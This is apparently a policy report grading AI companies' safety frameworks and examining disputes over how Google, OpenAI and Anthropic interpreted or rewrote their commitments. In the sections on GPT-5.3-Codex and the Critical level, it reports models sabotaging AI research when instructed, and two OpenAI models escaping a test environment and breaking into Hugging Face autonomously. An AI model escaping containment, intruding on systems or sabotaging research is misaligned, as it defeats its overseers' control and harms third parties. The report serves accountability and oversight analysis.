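| Company | Framework grade | Seoul commitments | G7 reporting | EU code | Institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Signed, framework published | Yes | Signed | Answered |
| OpenAI | C+ | Signed, framework published | Yes | Signed | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | C | Signed, framework published | Yes | Signed | Answered |
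| Meta | C- | Signed, framework published | No | Declined | Answered |
| xAI | D | Signed, framework published | No | Safety chapter only | No answer |
| Z.ai | D- | Signed, no framework | No | No public position | Answered |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | Not signed | No | No public position | No answer |
| DeepSeek | F | Not signed | No | No public position | No answer |
| Mistral AI | F | Signed, no framework | No | Signed | No answer |

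The G7 column refers to reporting under the Hiroshima code. Three of the six companies based in G7 countries had submitted reports. The three Chinese companies had not, but they are based outside the G7, so this is weaker evidence of neglect.

Signing the Seoul commitments poorly predicted a company's framework grade. Two signatories, Mistral AI and Z.ai, received an F and a D-, the same grades as the non-signatories DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud respectively. Publishing a framework predicted the grade much better, since the five companies that had published one ranked in the top five. Reviewers still criticised several of these five for weakening their pause pledges.

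The institute also found that companies with frameworks did not always test their models thoroughly. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute examined, and almost none had obtained a fully independent review of its safety evaluations. Anthropic and Meta said in the survey that they had substantially implemented their frameworks, but the institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims.

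Readers have reason to treat the grades cautiously. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators also measure agreement with positions that companies never promised to hold. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe.

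The framework grades are also less independent of Stelling and colleagues' scores than they look. The institute's own panel did the grading, but the institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. Both assessments rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than two separate investigations would provide. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments on modelling and monitoring risks, while the institute gave Google DeepMind the better grade.

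### Who signed the EU code?

Companies can openly choose among the parts of the EU code of practice, which has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two concern all providers of general-purpose AI, and the third concerns only those with the most advanced models.

Euronews reported in August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code (Kroet, 2025). In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. It listed xAI separately, for the safety and security chapter only, and did not list Meta.

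Meta had refused to sign any of the code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path". xAI said it supports AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, but according to TechInformed it criticised the rest of the code for "overreach". Both companies must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that they meet the duties covered by the parts of the code they didn't sign.

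Neither choice is a selective reading in the sense used here, because Meta made no promise under the code and xAI publicly made a smaller one. It would be selective if xAI later called itself a signatory without mentioning the chapters it did not sign, or if Meta cited the code's requirements against a competitor while declining them for itself.

xAI's choice also shows how little a signature reveals about practice. It announced in July 2025 that it would sign the chapter on the gravest risks, but in December Stelling and colleagues gave its framework just 5% for treating risks, the lowest score of the twelve in that area. Signing the safety chapter may still lead xAI to improve, since the Commission's AI Office can examine what it does. It isn't evidence that the company has strong safeguards.

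### Cost and commercial benefit

Companies may carry out the commitments that require the least effort. Joining a consortium or writing a list of prohibited uses takes little work, and almost all the White House signatories did both. Testing a model for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, self-replication and social bias requires specialists in many fields, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all of these.

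But cost doesn't explain which companies perform well. Apple is one of the richest companies in the world and came last. It had extended its existing bug bounty to the computing system behind its AI features, but not to the AI models themselves. Cost also doesn't explain why so few frameworks name an executive responsible for risk or provide for internal audit. These promises cost little to write down, and other industries offer examples to copy. But they limit executives' freedom to make their own decisions, and executives may be more reluctant to give that up than to spend money.

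Commercial benefit fits the White House results better. The commitment on public reporting is a good test of this because all its parts come from the same text and apply to the same companies. All sixteen companies reported capabilities, fifteen reported inappropriate uses, and twelve reported limitations. Only seven reported on risks to society, and five published safety evaluations that met the scorers' standard. Wang and colleagues note that the market clearly rewards companies for reporting what their models can do. A list of prohibited uses also protects a company when a customer misuses its product, while publishing a bad safety result brings neither benefit.

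The same explanation could account for the difference between training workers and informing citizens. Amazon, for example, offered free courses, aiming to teach AI skills to two million people. People who learn to use AI at work may become customers, but learning about its limitations may make them more cautious.

Benefits from regulators matter too. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies signing the EU code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025) reported that companies that decline to sign miss out on the legal certainty the code offers. Mistral AI signed the code but never published the framework it promised under the Seoul commitments, which offered it no comparable reward.

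Commercial benefit predicts which disclosures are popular, but companies also neglect some promises that would help their business. A bug bounty makes a product more secure, and a company has good reason to publicise one so that researchers will take part. Yet eight companies scored zero for the commitment on outside reporting of flaws.

### Secrecy and duties that don't fit

Companies can reasonably cite the need for secrecy to defend part of their record on model weights, since a detailed public account of their security measures could help a thief. They may also lack permission to reveal what they have told a government, so more than two of them could have been sharing information with governments privately.

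Secrecy is a limited defence, because a company can confirm that a safeguard exists without explaining how to defeat it. Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls. At least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that others could have said more. The need for secrecy does not justify neglecting public education, and it is a weak reason for not disclosing a bug bounty.

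Other companies may have scored badly because the commitments didn't suit them. The White House obtained nearly identical commitments from companies as different as OpenAI, which trains frontier models, and Palantir, which mostly doesn't. Wang and colleagues recommend writing separate commitments for companies in different parts of the industry.

The scores of the six Frontier Model Forum members help to separate neglect from poor fit, because all six build advanced models and the commitments should suit them. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The difference is especially clear for publishing safety evaluations, where five of the six members earned the point and none of the other ten did. Cohere and IBM had published evaluations, but the scorers gave them no point because the evaluations left out severe risks such as biological weapons. A maker of business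 software might reasonably think such tests irrelevant to its products.

Poor fit therefore explains much of the low total for safety evaluations, and weakens the argument that companies avoid publishing them purely for commercial reasons. But it doesn't explain the rest of the members' record. Three other promises fit all six companies, yet only three companies published the results of adversarial testing, two shared information with government, and one showed that it empowered its trust and safety team.

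### Missing documents or missing action?

A zero in the White House study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. IBM and Salesforce both sell security services that include protection against insider threats, but neither clearly stated that it applied them to its own models, though both probably protected those models in some way.

Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting promised the public any information, and companies averaged 64% on it. A company may have done plenty of red-teaming without publishing anything about it, but one that published no safety evaluations did not keep the reporting commitment, unless it can show that the commitment didn't cover its models.

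Asking the companies directly is one way to check for unpublished work. An MIT Technology Review journalist did this in 2024, a year after the first promises, and six of the original seven signatories replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and the reporting of flaws by outsiders. The companies could describe unpublished work in their replies, and the weak areas were still much the same. However, the replies were brief and nobody verified them.

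Anthropic reduces this uncertainty by keeping a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments and the actions it has taken on them. Readers can see which action the company thinks satisfies which commitment, and can dispute whether it does, though the page doesn't prove that Anthropic has done enough.

A company's documents can also make it look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues scored the framework and not the release, so this failure did not lower xAI's score. They acknowledge that their method may overrate companies that promise a lot and do little, and underrate careful companies that publish little. They point out that outsiders can't tell these companies apart without independent audits.

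## How do developers decide whether a promise applies to a particular model?

A company that makes a promise about its models usually also decides which models the promise covers. It can argue that putting a model online is not yet a proper release, that the model is not advanced enough to count, or that it lacks an ability that would trigger a safeguard. In 2025 Google treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment, and OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In 2026 OpenAI argued that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy that would have required an extra safeguard.

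### The White House scope clause

The White House commitments include a clause defining which models they cover, and companies signed two different versions of it. In the July 2023 version, promises that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Companies that joined in September signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

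The difference matters most for a company that is behind the leaders. Suppose that late in 2023 Amazon had released a language model that was better than Titan, its own best, but weaker than GPT-4. Amazon would have owed no safety report under the July text, which it had signed, but the September wording would have covered the model. The table adds three other models that Amazon might have released.

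| Hypothetical Amazon model | July wording | September wording |
|---|---|---|
| Better than Titan, weaker than GPT-4 | Left out | Covered |
| Better than every released model, weaker than one Amazon keeps in-house | Covered | Left out |
| Cheaper and weaker than Titan | Left out | Left out |
| Better than every model anywhere | Covered | Covered |

The in-house case depends on a very literal reading. The July text compares a new model with released models, while the September text compares it with models the company has "produced", which could include one it has never released. The drafters probably didn't intend to include unreleased models. They may have changed the wording because most of the September companies trailed the leaders, so the July version would have committed them to almost nothing about particular models.

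Both versions leave out weaker models, no matter how many people use them. The US think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the July commitments did not apply to systems only as capable as GPT-4 or, apparently, to narrower systems.

The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the frontier stays at the level of GPT-4, and almost any flagship model of 2025 would exceed it. If it refers to the day of each launch, the frontier rises as models improve, and a company that is always in second place never has to publish a report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, assume that the frontier moves.

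Wang and colleagues' White House scores rest partly on each company's flagship model. A July signatory whose flagship was less capable than the best models could argue that it owed no report on it, so a lower score for a missing report does not always mean the company broke its promise.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about whether Google had released it. Google couldn't easily use the scope clause to exclude the model, because it had advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

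Google put the model online on 25 March 2025 with the label "experimental". Anyone could use it for free, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, and Google published nothing about its safety tests.

Google then gave two explanations. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with model cards was "forthcoming". On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a model card because it considered the model an experimental release. The product head's explanation suggests that the report was not yet due, although the spokesperson's had implied that it was late.

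On 16 April, Google relabelled Gemini 2.5 Pro as a preview and published a six-page model card. The public had been using the model for 22 days by then. PauseAI describes the preview as essentially the same model. In May, Google said a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version, and a longer report appeared in late June.

A second complaint was about the UK's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which had tested earlier Gemini models. Fortune asked Google whether the institute or its American counterpart had tested this one, and Nolan and Kahn reported on 9 April that Google had not answered. Google had not mentioned outside testing in the first model card. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had been involved, but didn't name them. Google later told Time that it had shared the model with the UK institute only after the release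 on 25 March.

In July, a parliamentarian asked how the UK government assessed Google's compliance with the Seoul commitments. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussions with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She also welcomed a new safety framework from Google but did not say whether the company had complied.

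In late August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported Google's reply that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. Google said that outside testers, including the UK institute, had checked Gemini 2.5, but it gave no date in its statement.

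#### Which promise did Google break?

Google's critics have their best case under the White House text, in which Google had promised to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". A free service open to anyone is a public release in the ordinary sense, and the text makes no exception for experiments. But it also sets no deadline, so Google could have argued that a report three weeks after launch still kept the promise. That argument would have fitted the wording better than saying the release was experimental.

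The Seoul text supports the critics less than the letter suggests. PauseAI says that Google violated the spirit of the first commitment, but that commitment is to assess risks before deployment, which Google says it did. Companies also promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". Giving the UK institute access after launch may have been poor practice, since the institute could no longer find problems before the public did, but it wasn't clearly a breach.

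PauseAI's stronger charge is that Google's silence explicitly violated the promise to explain how, "if at all", governments take part in assessing risks. A company could argue that it only has to describe its process in general, not answer for each model. But a reporter had asked exactly the question this commitment covers, and Google didn't say publicly until August that the UK institute had been involved.

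Nolan and Kahn also cite the Hiroshima code, but it is the weakest basis for a complaint because the G7 launched it without a list of company signatories.

The "experimental" defence does poorly on the five tests from earlier in the report. It has little support in the text and conflicts with the White House document's reason for reporting, which is that users should understand the limits of the systems they use. Google offered it nine days after launch, when journalists were already asking questions. Google was open about the label, but the product head's explanation, as PauseAI records it, did not address the promise about public releases.

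It is harder to judge whether Google applied the promise evenly. Google called the model its most capable when advertising it and an experiment when explaining the missing model card. Both descriptions can be true, so the difference is only weak evidence of a double standard. Better evidence would be whether Google had published model cards for other experimental releases that did well in safety tests.

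Google may also have acted without much calculation, launching before its paperwork was ready and then choosing a label that made the delay sound like policy. OpenAI also published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launch, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 thin. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that companies were under more pressure than before to be first. Google's reading of "release" was convenient and probably selective, but one launch can't prove that.

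The parliamentarians' request for a definition of deployment would have closed the gap. It also shows that Google had not yet agreed to one.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI had a better argument in 2025 for not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, Nolan reported.

This fits the joint commitments fairly well. A model that is less capable than its developer's other models does not exceed the industry frontier, at least if the frontier is updated as new models come out. It also falls outside the Seoul definition, which covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. OpenAI's position would be harder to defend if "current" in the White House text meant July 2023, because the commitment would then apply to GPT-4.1 as long as it was more capable than GPT-4.

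OpenAI's own *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives less support for exempting GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it is not at the frontier. The framework, updated that April, covers any deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address, and a model can fall behind on benchmarks and still be dangerous. The framework also promises safety results for "major deployments", and a popular model could be a major deployment without being the best one. OpenAI might reasonably answer that stronger models had already passed the same tests, but that is a different argument from saying that GPT-4.1 is not at the frontier.

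OpenAI was open about its decision and gave a rule that others could apply, so the decision looks like a fair interpretation of a narrow promise. One could test whether OpenAI applies the rule evenly by checking whether it also withholds reports on trailing models when their results are flattering.

The purpose of the reporting promise is still a reason to apply it to GPT-4.1, since people who build products on the model need to know its limits whether or not o3 is better.

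### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software with little supervision, on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then secure the model against theft and prevent outsiders from misusing it. The requirements for High models in cybersecurity, but not in the other two categories, also include safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. These safeguards apply when OpenAI uses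 the model on a large scale internally.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the model "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI accepted that High safeguards applied even though the label was precautionary, except for the safeguard against misalignment, which it did not accept applied.

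#### The two readings

The Midas Project read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model rated High for cyber capability that is used internally at large scale. OpenAI said the framework required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as carrying out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack.

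| Passage in the framework | What it contains | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber | Misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", with no mention of autonomy | Midas Project |
| Risks listed beside those safeguards | A model that can bypass OpenAI's controls is a danger "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI |
| Responses to long-range autonomy | A misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any category | Both, in different ways |
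| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy as one way to show that the risk is low enough | Midas Project |

OpenAI's reading has a basis in the framework's text. The safeguards appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so it makes sense to match each one to a risk in the neighbouring column. The only risk there that involves a misaligned model is that it could bypass OpenAI's controls, and the framework links that risk to long-range autonomy. A model that can't act alone for long shouldn't pose it.

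The passage on responses to long-range autonomy complicates this. It appears in a table of capabilities that OpenAI was still researching, and the natural reading is that an autonomous model needs a misalignment report once it is High in any capability. An autonomous model with High cyber capability would then already need a report, so the separate cybersecurity entry would be nearly redundant if, as OpenAI reads it, it applies only to autonomous models. OpenAI could reply that the research table's heading is "Potential response", which is weaker than a requirement.

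The appendix is the best evidence for the Midas Project's reading. It lists claims that OpenAI could use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. One is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is autonomy evaluations showing that the model can't act alone in the way OpenAI fears. On this view, showing that a model lacks autonomy is a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to skip it. The appendix is only illustrative, but it would be odd to include that claim if the requirement never applied to models without autonomy.

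In practice, the two readings therefore differ on the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could still have used GPT-5.3-Codex internally, but it had to write a report and support it with evidence. OpenAI could skip the report under its own reading because it had no evidence of long-range autonomy.

#### What the facts show

If High cyber capability is enough on its own to trigger the safeguards requirement, OpenAI probably broke its framework. It was monitoring all internal use of its Codex tools through standard software, which suggests large-scale use. But the monitoring ran after the event, and OpenAI wrote that it "does not protect against harm" in a way that would be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. OpenAI also wrote that the monitoring suggested the model had a low tendency towards misalignment.

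If autonomy is also necessary, the outcome depends on whether the model had it, and OpenAI's evidence was weak. The company admitted that "we do not currently have robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and relied on proxy tests, such as TerminalBench, that measure related skills. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*) that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

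Some findings in the system card support OpenAI's position. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested the model on planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, and the model solved none of the tests. It also failed three of fifteen scenarios in OpenAI's own simulated networks, including the one that required evading an intrusion detection system.

Other findings in the same document suggest the opposite. The model solved the remaining twelve scenarios, and OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that it was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on what a model cannot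 do. Its tasks were short, however, so they provide little direct evidence about long-range autonomy.

The two properties also overlap. A model can qualify as High in cybersecurity by being able to automate an attack from beginning to end, which OpenAI said it couldn't rule out. Such a model nearly meets the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, although that definition also includes tricking people when an attack requires it.

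The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks that test whether models can complete tasks on their own. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected the claim that the rules were ambiguous, saying "it doesn't look ambiguous to me."

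#### How OpenAI's reading does on the tests

Both readings fit the text, but the Midas Project's fits better. Earlier statements are of limited help. When OpenAI introduced the framework, it listed long-range autonomy among the areas where it was still developing evaluations, which makes long-range autonomy an odd precondition for a safeguard. An April 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards of this kind. Its author was not arguing a side in a dispute at the time, but the commentary is one outsider's summary, not a statement by OpenAI.

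OpenAI does worst at applying the same standard of evidence to each condition. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but as lacking autonomy because it had not found evidence of autonomy. It was much more cautious about the condition that led to safeguards it had already built than about the one that would have required safeguards it did not yet have.

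OpenAI does better on openness. It admitted in the system card that "the existing wording in our Preparedness Framework is ambiguous", explained what it had meant, and disclosed weaknesses in both its monitoring and its autonomy tests. Critics drew much of their case from that document. Google had given them far less information.

The evidence from the timing is mixed. OpenAI published its interpretation on launch day, before the Midas Project's complaint became news. But it said it had "recently realized" the problem, and this was the first model for which the interpretation mattered in cybersecurity. OpenAI also presented the interpretation as the original meaning, rather than as a revision, and left any change in wording to future versions of the document.

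The evidence suggests that OpenAI narrowed the promise in its own favour, but it doesn't prove this, because the neighbouring column gives real support to OpenAI's reading. A regulator that preferred the other reading would consider the same conduct a breach.

#### Does the California law apply?

The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

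It isn't clear which document the California law would apply to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it, not the Preparedness Framework, is the company's framework under that law. It describes a similar level of cyber capability but has no clause requiring misalignment safeguards for internal use at that level. The document is undated, so it doesn't show whether it applied in February 2026. If it did, OpenAI could have broken the voluntary Preparedness Framework without breaking its legal framework, though the law also forbids misleading statements about compliance.

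### The Critical level

A later case was a harder test of OpenAI's February reading. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released and treated as High in cybersecurity. The other was more capable and had not been released.

The models reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to satisfy even OpenAI's stricter condition for misalignment safeguards. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). OpenAI later said that the protections on its public products would have prevented the incident, which implies that the test environment lacked at least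 some of them.

#### Had the Hugging Face models reached Critical?

Johnston, Calvin and others also argued that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. Once a model crosses it, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

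Johnston thought a plain reading supported Critical, but he acknowledged that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not have covered every severity level, and that the most serious kind could mean gaining control of the core of an operating system. He mentioned this wording even though it hurt his case, which counts in favour of his reading.

His caveat only affects the route based on zero-days. The other route has no severity requirement and depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target, whether the strategy was new, and how much guidance the models had. The framework defines none of these criteria, and the attack alone isn't enough to judge them.

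OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the threshold, but it promised a technical report after a review. A company can't fail the evenness test on a reading it has not stated, but without an answer, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI thought the flaws were too minor, the target was too weak, or something else.

#### GPT-6 Astra

A few weeks later, OpenAI applied the Critical level for the first time, to a different model, Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then unreleased. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the threshold, and released the model two days later.

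The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes two zero-days that Astra found while taking a test based on recent browser flaws. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a well-defended browser and combined flaws in an operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user account. These results are close to the severity that Johnston had suggested might be necessary.

OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved in the Hugging Face incident and that it is the first model the company has designated as Critical. This implies that neither model involved in the incident has that designation. *Path to Astra* shows in some detail that Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a reason to treat the two differently. But it doesn't compare Astra with the unreleased model from the incident, and that comparison matters more for a rule about halting development.

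The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra until it had set higher security requirements, and restarted the biggest on 28 August. The formal Critical designation came four days later.

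On a formal reading, OpenAI did not have to halt before 1 September, because it had not yet found that Astra was Critical, and by that date it had its new requirements. The framework partly supports this reading, since it requires additional safeguards rather than a full halt for models that OpenAI only expects to become Critical.

In February, though, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as soon as it couldn't rule High out. If it had applied the same rule to Astra, the duty to halt would have begun by 7 August. OpenAI would then have to show that it had either already specified the new standards or stopped work on Astra until it did. Its account of smaller-scale work doesn't include enough dates to establish either.

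The Astra decision still counts in OpenAI's favour. The company put its flagship model in the most dangerous category, said so publicly and delayed parts of its development, all of which had drawbacks for the company. It also restricted the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers at first. But OpenAI alone judged that the safeguards were sufficient for release, as its framework allows. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

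OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, it judged Astra by the 2025 definition of Critical.

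## Does rewriting a safety framework keep or break the original promise?

Google and OpenAI defended their conduct by interpreting their existing promises, while Anthropic has more often changed its promises. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this with a pledge that applies only in certain competitive situations. It announced the change and explained why, so this was an open revision rather than a selective reading. But Anthropic made some of its earlier changes less openly, and a promise is weak if the company can withdraw it whenever keeping it looks disadvantageous.

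### The 2023 pledge

Anthropic built its first policy around AI safety levels, modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection of the model's weights and stronger safeguards on its use.

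Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could make them safe. In a separate list of commitments, it promised to pause training before a model's abilities exceeded the security measures in place. It expected its main level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

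Anthropic also anticipated the excuse that other companies were no safer. It measured a model's danger against a baseline, and explained in a note in the policy that the baseline would exclude other companies' language models because including them could lead to a "race to the bottom". Even if competitors' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to pose one.

Williams and Freund quote the policy's one narrow exception, which was that Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy gave the example of a "clearly bad actor" developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, where AI would help with the defence.

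On the same day, Anthropic (2023) announced the policy in softer language. It described a temporary pause as something the system "implicitly requires", called the commitments its current best guess, and predicted that it would almost certainly have to correct course. The board would have to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company accountable.

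### What Anthropic changed

The table shows the changes that most affect the pledge. The reasons are Anthropic's own.

| Clause | Old wording | New wording | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitors (October 2024) | Loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency | May lower safeguards if another developer reaches or nears a threshold without equivalent ones | Anthropic would add little to the risk |
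| Next safety level (March 2025) | Define level 4 tests before training a level 3 model | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
| Theft by insiders (May 2025) | Standard excludes only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | Standard excludes all sophisticated insiders and all whom a state has compromised | Misuse by many users is likelier than theft |
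| Pause (February 2026) | Don't train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Delay only when clearly ahead, or when all close competitors have strong safeguards | A lone pause could put the least careful developers in front |
| Security against states (February 2026) | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | A recommendation to the whole industry | One company can't make the industry safe |

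#### The 2024 exception

The October 2024 change had large consequences for the pledge but attracted little attention. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens by describing itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the same version, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic widened its exception. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. It now applied if another developer was passing one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and creating a serious risk for the world. If Anthropic lowered its own requirements, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

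A reader could easily miss the exception in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which was in force until February 2026. It is in note 17, attached to a sentence about who approves changes to the policy. The rules on pausing are two pages earlier and don't mention it. None of the changelog's eleven entries on the most notable changes of October 2024 covers the wider exception. The changelog describes the update as more flexible "while maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

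Anthropic therefore published the new condition but did little to tell people about it. This change does worse on the openness test than the much larger rewrite of 2026.

#### The 2025 changes

Anthropic had promised to define each safety level before training models of the level below, so that it would always have limits ready for its next model. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it released with level 3 safeguards.

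Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had still not fully defined level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for level 4. But Obsolete noted that the original commitment also covered tests for the warning signs of level 4, and that the current policy had no detailed tests for them.

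Anthropic stated in its changelog that it had decided not to keep the commitment. The summary on its website mentions only the commitment that replaced it, so someone who relied on the summary would not learn that Anthropic had dropped the earlier one.

Anthropic also committed a breach if Claude Opus 4 first triggered the level 3 tests in training before 31 March, because Anthropic should already have had its level 4 tests by then. If the model first triggered them later, Anthropic had changed the rule in time. The policy and changelog don't show which happened, and Anthropic said it had applied level 3 safeguards only because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

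The security change came on 14 May, shortly before the launch. Level 3 security is supposed to protect model weights from criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and a company's own employees. After the change, the standard no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. It still required protection against other employees, who are the least able to steal the weights.

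Anthropic said the biological weapons scenario it feared at this level involved many people using an unguarded model, and it thought they were more likely to get one by bypassing the safeguards than by stealing the weights. It added that only a few employees might be able to steal them. This is plausible, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The timing also counts against Anthropic, because it narrowed the standard just before having to meet it for the first time. It disclosed the change on its website as a "minor revision" to a footnote.

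### What version 3 requires

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its level 3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, its plans include logging all critical development work and attempting ambitious security projects. The industry recommendations are stricter: they call for strong arguments that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely and, for models that automate research, security that could resist theft by well-resourced states. Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

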